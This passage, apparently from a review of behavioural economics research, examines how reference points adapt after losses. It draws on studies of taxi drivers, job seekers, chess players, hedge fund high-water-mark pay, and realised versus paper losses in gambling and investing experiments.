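The link between adaptation and choice is harder to interpret. If the value function is convex for losses, people who have adapted less should be more willing to hold a losing stock, because holding it is the gamble. In 552 decisions, Lee and colleagues found no significant direct effect of adaptation on selling. Among students who did not expect the price to rise, those who had adapted less were more likely to sell than those who had adapted more (25.5% compared with 15.5%). Among those who did expect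 a rise, the probabilities were 3.6% and 3.7%, respectively.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the value function becomes concave for large losses, so that people far below their reference point become cautious again. Barberis makes a similar point about people who stand to lose a large share of their wealth. But a price that would satisfy someone is closer to a goal than to a neutral outcome, so students with ambitious target prices and gloomy forecasts may instead have given up because they saw no chance of reaching their targets.

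The findings depend heavily on the analysis. *A Dynamic Model of Investor Decision-Making* (Lee, Kraeussl and colleagues, 2008), an earlier draft, appears to describe the same experiment, with the same number of students and the same average answers. In the draft, larger total losses make people more pessimistic, and adaptation encourages selling by lowering their expectations. In the 2010 version, larger total losses make people more optimistic, and pessimists who have adapted more are less likely to sell. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that the reference points people report are the ones that govern their appetite for risk. Testing that idea directly would require measuring people's reference points after a loss and then checking whether they predict the stakes people accept.

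### Adaptation at work and in unemployment

Outside the laboratory, economists have inferred the speed of adaptation from how hard people work or look for work. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, studied cab drivers, who choose when to end a shift. In their model, a driver works towards a reference level of earnings, which adjusts with a delay when the day goes better or worse than expected.

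The evidence comes from how the timing of drivers' earnings affects when they stop work. For a driver who has worked 8.5 hours, earning 10% more over the whole day raises the probability of stopping by 3%. The increase is 10% if all the extra money comes in the last hour, but extra money from the first four hours has little or no effect. Thakral and Tô take this to mean that the driver has absorbed an early windfall into the reference point by the end of the shift, while a recent one still counts as progress towards the target. On that reading, adaptation is nearly complete within about four and a half hours.

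A reference point that adjusts quickly could also help explain an older disagreement about whether taxi drivers work towards a daily target. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) used every New York taxi trip over five years and found that drivers generally work more when they can earn more, whether or not they expected the opportunity. This fits standard economics better than it fits a daily target, but a reference point could still influence when drivers stop. If they quickly get used to early windfalls, their behaviour over a whole day can look standard. Tiredness is another possible explanation for the timing pattern, because drivers who continue after a poor start may be less tired and so less likely to stop later.

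Job seekers seem to adapt much more slowly. In *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2017) studied unemployment benefits in Hungary using a model in which people compare their income with their recent income. People who have just lost their jobs search hard because their income is below the reference point. They search less as they get used to having less money, then search harder again as a benefit cut approaches. After the cut, their effort gradually falls again.

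*参照点依存ジョブ・サーチ* (2018), a Japanese summary of the article, describes a model in which the reference point is average income over the last N periods. If income dropped from 100 to 64 and stayed there, the reference point would fall by 36/N each period and reach 64 after N periods. With a constant adaptation rate, it would instead fall fastest at the start and never quite reach 64. The summary also describes two benefit schedules that pay the same total up to a given date. One stays level until that date and then falls. The other starts higher, falls partway through and falls again on that date. The comparison is useful because people reach the final cut with different recent incomes and therefore different reference points.

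DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the reference point adjusts slowly, and their model fits the rates at which people leave unemployment substantially better than most versions of the standard one. In *Evidence on Job Search Models from a Survey of Unemployed Workers*, DellaVigna, Heining and colleagues surveyed 6,349 German benefit recipients twice a week for four months. Search effort was flat at first, rose until benefits ran out and then declined. A model in which the reference point moves as people get used to a lower income fitted this pattern well, but so did one in which the cost of searching changes as unemployment continues.

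An adaptation rate therefore means little without a stated period. A driver may adjust to a good morning's earnings by the evening, while a person who has lost a job may keep comparing each month's income with their old salary. These studies also don't show how adaptation affects gambling. A job seeker below the reference point can close the gap by searching harder, but the agent in the running example can close it only by taking a risk.

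## Past peaks as reference points

Under the two-rate rule, an agent that adapts fully to gains and not at all to losses always measures its wealth from its past peak. Suppose the agent in the running example had once reached 121 before falling to 100 and then to 64. Its drawdown, the drop from its past peak to its current wealth, is 57.

Raising the reference point from 100 to 121 makes the agent less willing to bet on the original long shot. It will stake up to 5.09 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 36, down from 8.44, because a win would still leave it 21 short of its peak. With the reference point at 121, an increase in wealth from 64 to 100 adds only 5.9 units of value, while an increase from 100 to 121 adds 9.2. The agent will stake up to 13.37 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 57, which would return it to its peak.

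| Reference point | Largest acceptable stake to win 36 | Largest acceptable stake to win 57 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (wealth before the last fall) | 8.44 | 11.90 |
| 121 (past peak) | 5.09 | 13.37 |
| Fair stake | 4.00 | 6.33 |

A past peak shifts the agent's appetite towards longer bets. If the agent has 4 to stake and can choose any fair bet, its best choice is a 9.5% chance of winning 38 when its reference point is 100, and a 6.2% chance of winning 60 when its reference point is 121. The effect is smaller when the value function is less curved. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, an agent measuring from its peak stakes 4.23 to win 36 and 7.25 to win 57.

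A peak can also matter to someone who doesn't feel it as neutral. Suppose a fund manager invests the 64 for a client and will receive a fifth of anything above 121 at the end of the year. Winning 36 or 57 would earn the manager nothing, so they have no reason to gamble for either. Winning 67 would earn them 2, and because their fee can't fall below zero, they would stake the whole 64 for a one-in-ten chance of it. The agent that feels its peak as neutral wants to get back to 121 and suffers from every further loss, whereas the manager wants to get past 121 and loses nothing if the fund falls further, at least until the year ends. Both may gamble after a setback, but changing the contract would stop only the manager.

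### Do people measure from their peaks?

Gneezy's *Updating the Reference Level* (2005) reports a laboratory experiment on how earlier gains and losses affect risk-taking. Participants' decisions best fitted a reference point at the highest value the process had reached. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Baucells and colleagues that prices between the first and the last in a price path carried little weight. But Gneezy inferred the reference point from choices, while Baucells and colleagues asked people how they would feel.

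Anderson and Green (2018), in *Personal bests as reference points*, used a much larger dataset of 133 million blitz chess games played by 70,000 players on the Free Internet Chess Server. A player's rating goes up after a win and down after a loss. The server shows each player's current and best ratings on a public page and notifies players when they set a new best. Anderson and Green left out players who had set a personal best within their last 20 games, so that the old best had time to become a target.

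Players set 284,000 new personal bests in these games, about one for every 750 times someone played. The median player was 118 points below their best, and a win against an equal opponent usually adds 8 points. Anyone who used their peak as a reference point would therefore have been in the loss domain nearly all the time.

Anderson and Green first looked at quitting, which they defined as not starting another game within an hour. Among players who had just won, they compared those who set a new best rating with those who fell slightly short. Setting a new best raised the probability of quitting by 4.5 percentage points, or 20%. A loss-averse player has a reason to stop after a new best, because losing the next game could push the rating back below the old one. The increase was only 9% when the old best was less than 20 games old, so a peak seems to matter more once it has stood for a while.

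The second test was of effort, which is harder to observe. Ratings fluctuate around a player's true skill, so players with unusually high ratings tend to win less often than those ratings predict. This shortfall grew as players approached their personal bests, but stopped growing about 10 points away, roughly where a single win could set a new personal best. At the old personal best, players won about one percentage point more often than the earlier trend implied. Anderson and Green could not tell whether these players concentrated harder, picked overrated opponents or used a computer.

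Players whose ratings ended in 01 were also about 20% more likely to quit than players whose ratings ended in 99, but players did not play any better just before reaching a round number. A desire to stop on a pleasing number could explain the quitting in both cases, but it would not explain the extra wins near a personal best.

None of this is evidence about long shots. Anderson and Green's theory gives the player a fixed bonus for passing the old best and makes value linear on either side, so it doesn't require value to be convex below the peak. But chess does offer fair long shots, because the points at stake depend on the opponent's strength. A player can choose an opponent strong enough that a win adds 12 points, a loss costs 4, and the chance of winning is one in four. If value were convex below the peak, a player 12 points short of it should prefer this game to one against an equal,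 in which a win adds 8 and a loss costs 8. Anderson and Green worked out how such risk preferences would affect the choice of opponent and found no support for the prediction in their data. This is the closest their study comes to testing whether people gamble to regain a peak.

Players also differ in how they respond to their personal bests. *Personal bests and gender* (2024) covers 22 million official games by more than 250,000 players. It reports large differences between men and women, both in how well they play near a personal best and in whether they go on competing.

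An agent that cares about its past peak need not gamble most when it is furthest below that peak. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2022), in *Consumption-investment decisions with endogenous reference point and drawdown constraint*, model an investor who compares current spending with a fixed share of the most they have ever spent, and who must keep spending above a lower share of that maximum. The investor puts the largest proportion of wealth in risky assets when their wealth is near the level at which spending equals the reference, and a smaller proportion when they are richer or poorer. Poorer investors cannot afford a large loss because they need their remaining wealth to pay for the minimum spending.

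Liang and colleagues use a value function that is concave on both sides of the reference level, which rules out some of the gambling by assumption. They chose it partly because prospect theory's value function leads to extreme plans in this kind of model, in which the investor never spends an amount between the minimum and the reference level. Their result suggests that a floor under an agent's losses can matter as much as the past peak. The same is true of fund managers, whose floor is the point at which investors dismiss them.

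### How high-water-mark pay works

Hedge fund managers usually receive a management fee, a fixed percentage of the fund's assets, and a performance fee, a share of its gains. Under a high-water mark provision, the manager earns the performance fee only when the fund's share value passes its previous maximum, the high-water mark (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and Ross, 1998, *High Water Marks*). About 85% of the funds that reported to one large data vendor in 2020 had such a provision, according to *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Andrews and Gadgil, 2024).

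Suppose a fund rises from 100 to 121 in its first year, falls to 64 in the second, returns to 121 in the third and reaches 131 in the fourth. The manager receives a fifth of any gain above the fund's past peak. Ignoring the effect of fees on the fund's size, the manager earns 4.2 in the first year, nothing in the next two, and 2 in the fourth. The total of 6.2 is a fifth of the fund's overall gain of 31. If the manager instead received a fifth of every yearly gain, regardless of earlier losses, the fee for the third year alone would be 11.4, and total fees would be 17.6, more than half of the overall gain.

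In *Risk Choice under High-Water Marks*, Drechsler argues that if a manager received even a tiny fraction of every upward movement in a constantly fluctuating fund, the fees would soon leave the investor with nothing, because the upward movements add up without limit. Measuring gains from the fund's past peak prevents this.

It also creates the problem in the earlier example. Below the mark, a manager earns no performance fee whether the fund is slightly down or nearly worthless, and above it they share in every gain. The fee is like a call option, which pays the amount by which an asset's value exceeds a set threshold, or nothing if it falls short. Economists expected managers in this position to increase risk after a loss, since larger swings in the fund's value improve the chance of passing the mark. But whether a rational manager would do so depends on how long they expect to keep the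 job and what happens if they lose it.

### One payday

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studies a manager who receives a single option and collects on a fixed date. The manager is risk-averse about their own money. NYU Stern's *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the model in detail. If the fund ends at X and the threshold is P, the manager's final wealth is

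K + k × (X − P) if X is above P, and K otherwise,

where k is the manager's share of the gain and K is their salary and other wealth.

The manager's utility is flat for fund values from zero to P, then rises at a decreasing rate. A straight line from the utility at zero, tangent to the curve at a point above P, lies above the curve between zero and that point. For any fund value in that range, a gamble between the two ends with the same average value therefore gives higher expected utility than having that value for certain. So the manager plans to finish with the fund either worthless or at least as high as the tangent point.

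If utility is the square root of wealth and the manager has almost nothing apart from the fee, the line touches at twice the threshold. With a threshold of 121, a fund at 64 and only fair bets available, the manager would take a 26% chance of 242 and a 74% chance of zero. The manager aims so far above the threshold because a fund at exactly 121 pays them no more than a fund at zero. An agent that merely felt bad about being below its peak would have no reason to aim that high.

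In the full model, the manager trades continuously instead of placing a single bet. As the fund loses value, the manager's risky holdings shrink more slowly than the fund does. They therefore become an ever larger multiple of the fund's value, and the fund's volatility goes to infinity as its value goes to zero. The manager gambles for resurrection despite having an ordinary concave utility function and no reference point in the psychological sense.

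Options don't always encourage risk, though. When the fund is well above the threshold, the option magnifies the manager's exposure to the fund's gains and losses, so they may choose a less volatile portfolio than they would for their own money. Giving them more options makes them reduce volatility further. The slides show that if the manager has constant relative risk aversion, meaning that they would put the same share of their own money into risky assets however much they had, the share of the fund they initially put into risky assets gets closer to that level the further away the evaluation date is.

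### A job with no final date

A high-water mark replaces the single option with a series of them. Each time the fund reaches a new high, the manager collects a fee and the threshold moves up. Panageas and Westerfield (2009), in *High-water marks*, show that a manager with no fixed leaving date puts a constant fraction of the fund into risky assets, however far the fund has fallen, even though the manager is risk-neutral about money and has option-like pay. They conclude that convex pay leads to risk-seeking only in combination with a finite horizon.

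The manager holds back because a failed gamble would also destroy the fees from later years. Let X now be the fund's value as a fraction of its high-water mark. The value of the job to the manager is proportional to X^η, with

η = q / (q + ω).

Here q is the rate at which the manager discounts future fees, including an allowance for withdrawals and for the chance that the fund closes for unrelated reasons. The quality of the investment opportunities is measured by ω, which is half the square of the expected extra return per unit of risk. Since η lies between 0 and 1, the value of the job is concave in the value of the fund, so the manager behaves as if risk-averse, and more so when future fees are worth more to them.

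With a performance fee of one fifth, η must be above about 0.8 for the expected value of future fees to be finite, so this example uses η = 0.9. If this manager's fund has fallen from 121 to 64, they will stake at most about 6.1 of the fund's money, slightly less than the fair 6.33, on a one-off, one-in-ten chance of winning 57. With the same 64 and the same past peak, the agent with a felt reference point at 121 would stake 13.37, and the manager who collects on one fixed date would accept the bet only if it could take the fund above 121.

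### Dismissal and the next job

In practice, investors can dismiss a manager whose losses grow too large, and the manager can find other work. *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk Taking of Hedge Funds*, which tries to estimate managers' risk-taking from data, says that managers in Panageas and Westerfield's model don't gamble for resurrection because the model omits dismissal. But adding dismissal is not enough to make them gamble.

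Drechsler (2010), in *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, a paper published in 2014, adds a termination point and a payoff that the manager receives on leaving, such as the value of starting a new fund. A loss then gives the manager two opposing motives. The next performance fee is further away, which is a reason to take more risk, and so is nearer dismissal, which is a reason to take less. The share of the fund in risky assets becomes

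M × (1 − D/X),

where M is the constant share from Panageas and Westerfield's model and D depends on the terms of dismissal. If D is positive, the manager reduces risk as the fund falls. If D is negative, the manager increases it.

Suppose investors will dismiss the manager if the fund falls to half its peak, which is 60.5 in the example. With η = 0.9 and no management fee, Drechsler's formulas give the following results.

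| Payoff on dismissal, as a share of what the job is worth at the peak | Risky share at the peak of 121 | Risky share at 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 M | 0.05 M |
| 0.30 | 0.68 M | 0.39 M |
| 0.54 | 1.00 M | 1.00 M |
| 0.57 | 1.08 M | 1.14 M |

A manager with no outside option takes half the usual risk even when the fund is at its peak, and almost none when it is close to the termination point. When the outside option is worth about 0.54, the motives for caution and for gambling cancel out, and above that the manager gambles after losses.

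The reversal is much weaker than the caution. Drechsler requires the manager's expected fees to be finite, and with a performance fee of one fifth this condition limits how negative D can be. A manager whose fund has halved can then raise the fund's risky share by at most about 20% from its level at the peak. In Carpenter's model, the same setback can push risk up without limit as the payday approaches.

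The closer to the peak investors set the termination point, the less risk the manager takes, whatever the fund's current value. Withdrawals encourage risk-taking, because they shrink the fund and so make its future fees less worth protecting. If investors start withdrawing faster after the fund drops below some level, the manager takes more risk below that level and less near the high-water mark, where there is still time to avoid triggering the faster withdrawals.

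The management fee can encourage caution, because the manager receives it only while they keep the job. It can also encourage risk, because it takes money out of the fund, just as a withdrawal does. Drechsler finds that either effect can dominate, although he expects a higher fee to reduce risk-taking in general. *Hedge fund fee structure and risk exposure* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the fee encourages risk because it insures the manager against going without a performance fee. In that model, too, the threat of dismissal after a large drawdown changes how risk varies with the fund's distance below its mark. Risk would otherwise keep rising with distance, but the threat makes it either decline throughout or rise at first and then decline.

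A manager paid mainly through the management fee should put the fund's survival first. Lan, Wang and Yang (2013), in *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, estimate that management fees make up most of a manager's total compensation. In their model, a risk-neutral manager borrows less after poor performance to help the fund survive.

### What fund managers do after losses

Researchers usually test these predictions by comparing a fund's volatility in the first and second halves of a year. If managers gamble to get back to their high-water marks, funds below the mark in June should become more volatile by December, relative to funds above it.

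Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2001), in *Careers and Survival*, found no such effect in hedge funds and commodity trading advisors, which are similar funds that mainly trade futures. Changes in a fund's volatility depended instead on its rank among its competitors. Funds that had done well by June reduced their volatility, but there was only limited evidence that poor performers increased theirs. The funds at the very bottom, which had the most to gain from a long shot, increased volatility less than funds in the middle.

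They attributed this to managers' fears for their careers. About 20% of the trading advisors disappeared from the data each year, and volatile funds were more likely to close. Brown and colleagues also followed 715 hedge fund managers listed in an annual directory from 1989 to 1995. Of these, 278 had disappeared before the final year, and they found only five cases of a manager returning. A manager can leave the directory for a good job elsewhere, so disappearance isn't always failure. But if most managers had poor prospects outside the industry, their situation matched the top rows of the table above, where losses lead to caution.

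Aragon and Nanda (2012), in *Tournament Behavior in Hedge Funds*, found that managers increased risk after poor performance, but significantly less in funds with a high-water mark. The funds without a mark also had incentive fees, but their managers can start each year with a fresh threshold, so a failed gamble this year doesn't make next year's fee any harder to earn. A manager with a mark must first recover the loss. Risk-shifting was also weaker in funds that faced little immediate danger of liquidation, which fits Panageas and Westerfield's emphasis on a long horizon.

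The most recent evidence comes from confidential reports that large hedge funds must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Andrews and Gadgil used these reports to study 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022. They could not see each fund's actual high-water mark, so they estimated it from past returns. Funds below the mark in June increased the standard deviation of their monthly returns by about 0.1 percentage points more than other funds (the paper's introduction gives 0.2). The average standard deviation was 4%, so the change is real but very small, and far smaller than the doubling of stakes in the running example.

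| Study | Data | Response to poor performance relative to other funds | Response to being below the high-water mark or losing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Commercial database, 1989–1998 | Good performers reduce risk, and poor performers change little | None found |
| Aragon and Nanda | Hedge funds with and without high-water marks | Poor performers increase risk | Risk increases, but less in funds with a mark |
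| Andrews and Gadgil | Regulatory filings, 2013–2022 | Both the best and the worst increase risk | Small increase |

Andrews and Gadgil suggest that differences in the data explain much of their disagreement with Brown and colleagues. Funds choose whether to report to a commercial database, and some hide or smooth their bad returns. Smoothing makes a fund look less volatile after losses than it is, so it could conceal the behaviour the researchers were looking for. Funds have less reason to hide or smooth returns in a compulsory, confidential filing. The commercial data also contained smaller funds, and the industry may have changed between the two studies. The filings cannot show which of these differences matters most.

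The effect is small on average, but it also varies widely between years. In 2022, funds below their marks increased monthly volatility by about 0.8 percentage points more than other funds did, while in 2020 they increased it by about 0.3 points less. A stable psychological pull towards the past peak would be unlikely to change sign like this, although market conditions in those years may have limited what managers could do.

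Differences between funds are more informative. Being below the mark was associated with an extra increase in volatility of about 0.3 percentage points in funds whose investors could withdraw all their money within 30 days, and with almost no extra increase in funds that didn't allow such withdrawals. This matches Drechsler's prediction that withdrawals encourage risk-taking. Funds that borrowed increased volatility less than funds that didn't, perhaps because their lenders would not allow a larger increase.

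Whether managers had their own money in the fund made a similar difference. Andrews and Gadgil found that being below the mark went with an extra increase of about 0.3 percentage points when managers had no stake in the fund, and almost none when they did. If managers treated the peak as their neutral point, they should have been at least as eager to regain it with their own savings at risk. Instead, the gambling seems to come mostly from managers who would share in a recovery but not in a further loss.

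## Realised and unrealised losses

A manager whose fund is far below its high-water mark can sometimes leave and start another fund, whose mark begins at its opening value. People may do something similar with mental accounts. A mental account is a set of outcomes that a person evaluates together, such as the gains and losses on one stock or from one evening at a casino. A loss is a paper loss while the account is open, and becomes a realised loss when the person closes the account by selling the stock or paying what they owe. Closing the account is supposed to move the reference point to current wealth at once, without the gradual adaptation described earlier.

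### Why closing an account should matter

The argument has three premises, and each predicts something about the next bet.

1. People judge the outcomes in an open account together. An agent that has lost 36 therefore sees a chance of winning 36 as a chance to finish level, and overpays for it.
2. Realising an outcome closes the account. Handing over money that is already lost should therefore change the next bet, even though the agent learns nothing from doing so and becomes no poorer.
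3. A new account starts at zero. The next bet should therefore be the one the agent would make with no history at all.

Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, turn these premises into a model with straight lines instead of curves. After a paper loss, winnings that reduce the loss are multiplied by λ, just as further losses are. After a paper gain, losses that only use up the gain escape λ, because the person is playing with the house's money. Both rules make people bolder while the account is open. For the usual one-in-ten chance of winning 36, with λ = 2, the largest acceptable stakes are:

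| Previous outcome | Straight lines | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Paper loss of 36 | 4.00 | 8.44 |
| Paper gain of 36 | 4.00 | 3.24 |
| Loss or gain of 36, realised | 2.00 | 0.11 |

If the value function is a straight line on each side of the reference point, leaving a loss unrealised doubles the stake an agent will accept but never raises it above the fair price of 4. People can therefore bet more after paper losses than after realised ones without overpaying for long shots.

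### Handing over the money

Before 2016, some studies had found that people take more risk after a loss, and others that they take less. Imas (2016) argued in *The Realization Effect* that both were right, because people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one.

In the first of his four experiments, participants received $8 in an envelope and could stake up to $2 on each of four rolls of a die. If their number came up, they received seven times their stake. The lottery was a long shot but favourable, returning about $1.17 on average for each dollar staked. After the third roll, one group took the money they had lost out of the envelope and handed it to the experimenter, while the other group only learned how much they had lost. Everyone then chose a stake for the last roll.

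Among people who had lost all three times, Imas found that those who had handed over the money cut their next stake by 15 cents on average, while those who had kept it in the envelope raised theirs by 23 cents. The handover changed nobody's wealth or information, so an expected-utility agent would have staked the same in either group. Imas found the same effect in a second experiment, held online, where participants typed "closed" to transfer their losses to another account.

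Imas also used existing data to support his account of the earlier disagreement. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments, because the older studies differed in many ways besides whether losses were realised. In the experiments, people did not choose whether to realise their losses.

### What replicated

In Mannheim, Merkle and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 203 participants and the same rules, but in euros. Of these participants, 115 lost all three rolls. Those who handed over their losses cut their average stake from €0.80 to €0.68, while those with paper losses raised theirs from €0.78 to €0.82. The difference between these changes was 16 cents, 42% of the 38 cents in the first experiment, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Pooling the two experiments gives a clearly significant difference of 24 cents.

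The replication found hardly any loss chasing. Its 95% confidence interval for the change in stakes runs from a fall of 9 cents to a rise of 17, which excludes the 23-cent rise in Imas's data. One possible reason is that people didn't need to raise their stakes to recover their losses. By the last roll, the average participant with a paper loss was down about €2.67. A win paid a profit of six times the stake, so a stake of 45 cents would have been enough to break even, and they were already staking more than that.

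Merkle and colleagues also found that people who had realised a loss staked 22 cents less than they had on their first roll. If a new account started at zero, the two stakes should have been about the same. The stakes may have fallen partly because people lost interest in the lottery, since the group with paper losses also finished 16 cents below its first stake.

The effect was larger after gains. Among the 71 people who were ahead after three rolls, those with paper gains raised their stakes by 13 cents, and those who had received their winnings cut theirs by 9 cents. In Imas's data, where only 24 people were ahead, Merkle and colleagues found a gap of 55 cents in the same direction. They also checked whether people avoid risking more than their winnings. Of the 12 people who were ahead by no more than €2, 11 staked no more than they had won. This only weakly supports the house-money idea,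 because most people in the experiment staked less than a euro anyway.

Two further experiments, with 304 participants in total, replaced the long shot with an even chance or a likely small win, keeping the average return the same.

| Lottery | Payout, as a multiple of the stake | Gap after losses | Gap after gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chance in six (Imas) | 7 | $0.38 | $0.55 |
| One chance in six (Merkle and colleagues) | 7 | €0.16 | €0.22 |
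| One chance in two | 2.33 | €0.08 | −€0.03 |
| Five chances in six | 1.4 | €0.05 | €0.00 |

The gap is the change in the stake after a paper outcome minus the change after a realised one. None of the gaps in the last two rows is significant, and Merkle and colleagues conclude that the effect occurs only with long shots. In their model, this is because a person with a paper loss wants a bet that can recover it, and a small prize is often not enough. In the even-chance lottery, people who could no longer break even cut their stakes by 38 cents on average, while those who still could raised theirs by 11 cents. Only 22 people had paper losses in that lottery, though, and the difference was not significant.

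The evidence that losses have no effect in these lotteries is weaker than the table suggests. Only 37 people were behind in the even-chance lottery and 70 in the other, so neither result rules out a gap of 16 cents. People also staked around €1.50 on average from the start, which left them less room to increase their stakes before reaching the €2 limit. But Nielsen (2019), in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, reached a similar conclusion with a different task. Her participants tended to choose lotteries with likely small gains and unlikely large losses, and it made little difference whether earlier outcomes had been realised.

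The way a loss is realised matters too. Merkle and colleagues replicated Imas's online experiment, but the result became unreliable when they changed the design slightly. Whether people took more or less risk after typing "closed" depended on how the instructions related the last round to the first three. Typing a word may not close an account as reliably as giving up cash. Giving up lottery tickets may not close one reliably either. *A Clean Slate* (Zhang, Imas and Clark, 2024) reports that participants in *Behavior When the Chips Are Down* (Stivers, Tsang and colleagues, 2020) bet with tickets and chased their losses whether or not they had realised them.

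### Gamblers and investors

Zhang and colleagues tested a more realistic closure with 689 people who had gambled in the past year. Everyone started with an imaginary $10 and placed nine bets, each with a one-in-three chance of paying 2.5 times the stake, so the bets lost money on average. After six bets, about half withdrew their remaining money from one simulated gambling website and deposited it in another. The rest saw their balance and carried on.

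Among people without gambling problems, cashing out lowered the next bet by about 7% of the player's balance compared with carrying on. The estimated reductions were about 2% for people at risk and 6% for people with gambling problems, neither of them significant. The effect did not differ significantly between the three groups, so the experiment doesn't show that cashing out reduces betting only in people without gambling problems.

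The experiment also tested whether mental accounts explained why people became cautious after cashing out. After the last bet, Zhang and colleagues asked everyone who had cashed out how many gambling sessions they had played. Of these 356 people, 112 reported two sessions and placed the break exactly where they had changed websites. Their bets changed no more than anyone else's, though they should have fallen the most if closing a mental account makes people cautious. Cashing out also made people more likely to remember their balance correctly (about 64% did, compared with 38% of the others), but those who remembered it correctly did not bet significantly differently. Perhaps people can't describe their own mental accounts well. If they can, moving the money made some people cautious for a reason other than closing the account.

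Casino visitors can still win back the evening's losses until they walk out. Flepp, Meier and Franck (2021), in *The effect of paper outcomes versus realized outcomes on subsequent risk-taking*, therefore treated outcomes within a visit as paper and outcomes of earlier visits as realised. In their records of individual slot machine play, people took more risk within a visit after both losses and gains, especially large ones. They took less risk after a comparatively large loss on an earlier visit, while realised gains and smaller realised losses had no effect. An earlier study from the same university, *When do reference points update?* by Rüdisser, Flepp and Franck, also found that small losses had no effect, but found that small gains made people more cautious on the next visit.

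These results fit Imas's theory, but leaving a casino differs from handing over an envelope of cash because visitors choose when to go and have time to get used to a loss before they return. Gradual adaptation could therefore produce part of the pattern. Meyer and Pagel's *Fully Closed: Individual Responses to Realized Gains and Losses* avoids the problem of choice by studying investors whose mutual funds shut down and returned their money. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, investors forced to realise a loss were significantly less likely to reinvest than those forced to realise a gain.

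A complete reset predicts neither of these field results. If every new account starts at zero, a large realised loss should affect the next visit no more than a small one, and investors should reinvest as readily after a loss as after a gain. The field results and the low stakes in Mannheim suggest that realising a loss can stop people from chasing it without making them forget it. They seem to become more cautious than someone with no history. Shrinking wealth or distrust of the investment could explain some of that caution, at least outside the laboratory.

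### Plans made before the loss

If people know that losses tempt them to gamble, they can decide in advance when to stop. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, studied 187,521 customers of an online broker that required them to set two limits whenever they opened a position. One limit closed the position after a certain loss and the other after a certain gain. Customers could later change either limit or close the position by hand.

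Of the traders, 46% usually planned to accept only a small loss while waiting for a larger gain, 32% usually did the opposite, and 22% set equal limits. They most often moved the loss limit further away when a position was losing money, and sold before reaching the gain limit when it was making money. Allowing for borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time positions closed, the median loss limit was 5.5 points larger than the gain limit.

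Traders may change their minds because they learn something about the market, so Heimer and colleagues also ran an experiment in which there was nothing to learn. Participants could bet 50 cents on a fair coin flip up to 26 times and stop whenever they liked. Some first set limits on their total gain and loss, which the experimenters enforced. Among those who went on to bet, 84% set a tighter limit on losses than on gains. The average limits were $4.20 for losses and $7.99 for gains.

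Under the plans, a person who won the first flip would have been 12 percentage points more likely to continue beyond the third round than a person who lost it. Among people without limits, who decided as they went along, winners of the first flip were instead 27 points less likely to continue. The version published in 2025 also concludes that people plan to stop after losses but then chase them.

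Two differences may explain why the coin-flip results seem to conflict with those from the even-chance lottery in Mannheim, where people with paper losses didn't raise their stakes. Someone who has just lost one 50-cent flip can win everything back on the next, whereas some people in Mannheim had lost too much to recover on the final bet. Heimer and colleagues also looked at whether people continued, while Merkle and colleagues looked at how much they staked.

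While the agent in the running example still has 100, it may expect that if it falls to 64, it will treat 64 as normal and stake almost nothing on the long shot. But if its account is still open then, it will see 64 as a loss and overpay for the long shot. An agent can also make the opposite mistake, expecting to keep chasing a loss when it will actually treat the lower amount as normal.

In Heimer and colleagues' preferred model, the reference point stays at starting wealth throughout, and people make no mistake about it. They start betting because they overweight the small chance of a long winning run. After a loss, the curvature of the value function affects their decision more than that chance does. For example, a person with the square-root function who has lost $10 values stopping at −6.3 and another $10 flip at −4.5 on average, so they continue. After winning $10, they value stopping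 at 3.2 and another flip at 2.2, so they stop. Heimer and colleagues also tested a model in which people fail to foresee that their reference point will move, but it did not fit the data. People here probably failed to foresee how they would view a loss once they had it, rather than where their reference point would be.

Some people seem to anticipate the problem. When the experimenters enforced the limits, 95% of participants took the first bet, compared with 82% of those who couldn't bind themselves. Even fewer accepted a single flip offered on its own. But in another experiment, with 149 people, participants were just as willing to start when they knew they could override their limits. About 81% of those who reached a limit then went on betting. Limits that people can override may therefore lead them to take gambles they would otherwise have refused, without making them stop when they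 reach the limit.

Changing the question worked better. Heimer and colleagues let 160 people make the first bet, then asked them to set limits on their total loss and total gain, including the result of that bet. People again set much tighter limits on losses than on gains, whether they had won or lost the first bet. They had the same opportunities as people who were asked only whether to continue, so the urge to chase losses depended partly on how the experimenters described the choice.

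### The price of closing a losing account

Even when closing a losing account would calm an agent, the agent has a reason to wait if realising the loss is what makes it hurt. In *Realization Utility*, Barberis and Xiong model investors who feel a burst of pleasure when they sell at a gain and a burst of pain when they sell at a loss. The paper uses this to explain the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments more readily than losing ones.

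Suppose the agent whose holding has fallen from 100 to 64 feels gains and losses only when it sells. With a piecewise linear value function and λ = 2, selling now gives a value of −72. If the agent reinvests the 64 and later sells at 100, it gains 36, for a total of −36. If it had held until the price returned to 100, its total would have been zero. Selling at a loss is therefore never worthwhile, and investors in Barberis and Xiong's model never choose to do it.

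Real investors do sell at a loss, and Ingersoll and Jin (2012), in *Realization Utility with Reference-Dependent Preferences*, show that a curved value function can explain why. With the square-root function, selling at 64 lowers utility by only 12 units. Once the agent has reset its reference point, it can take its later gains in small pieces. Four separate gains of 9 add 3 units each, enough to offset the loss, and nine separate gains of 4 would add 18 in total. Because of diminishing sensitivity, one large loss can lower utility by less than many small gains raise it, so accepting the loss can be worth it for the later gains.

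So far, convexity has been a reason to hold a losing investment. If people applied that reasoning in every period, they would never sell at a loss. Ingersoll and Jin's investor looks further ahead and sees that keeping the old reference point also makes new gains harder to achieve.

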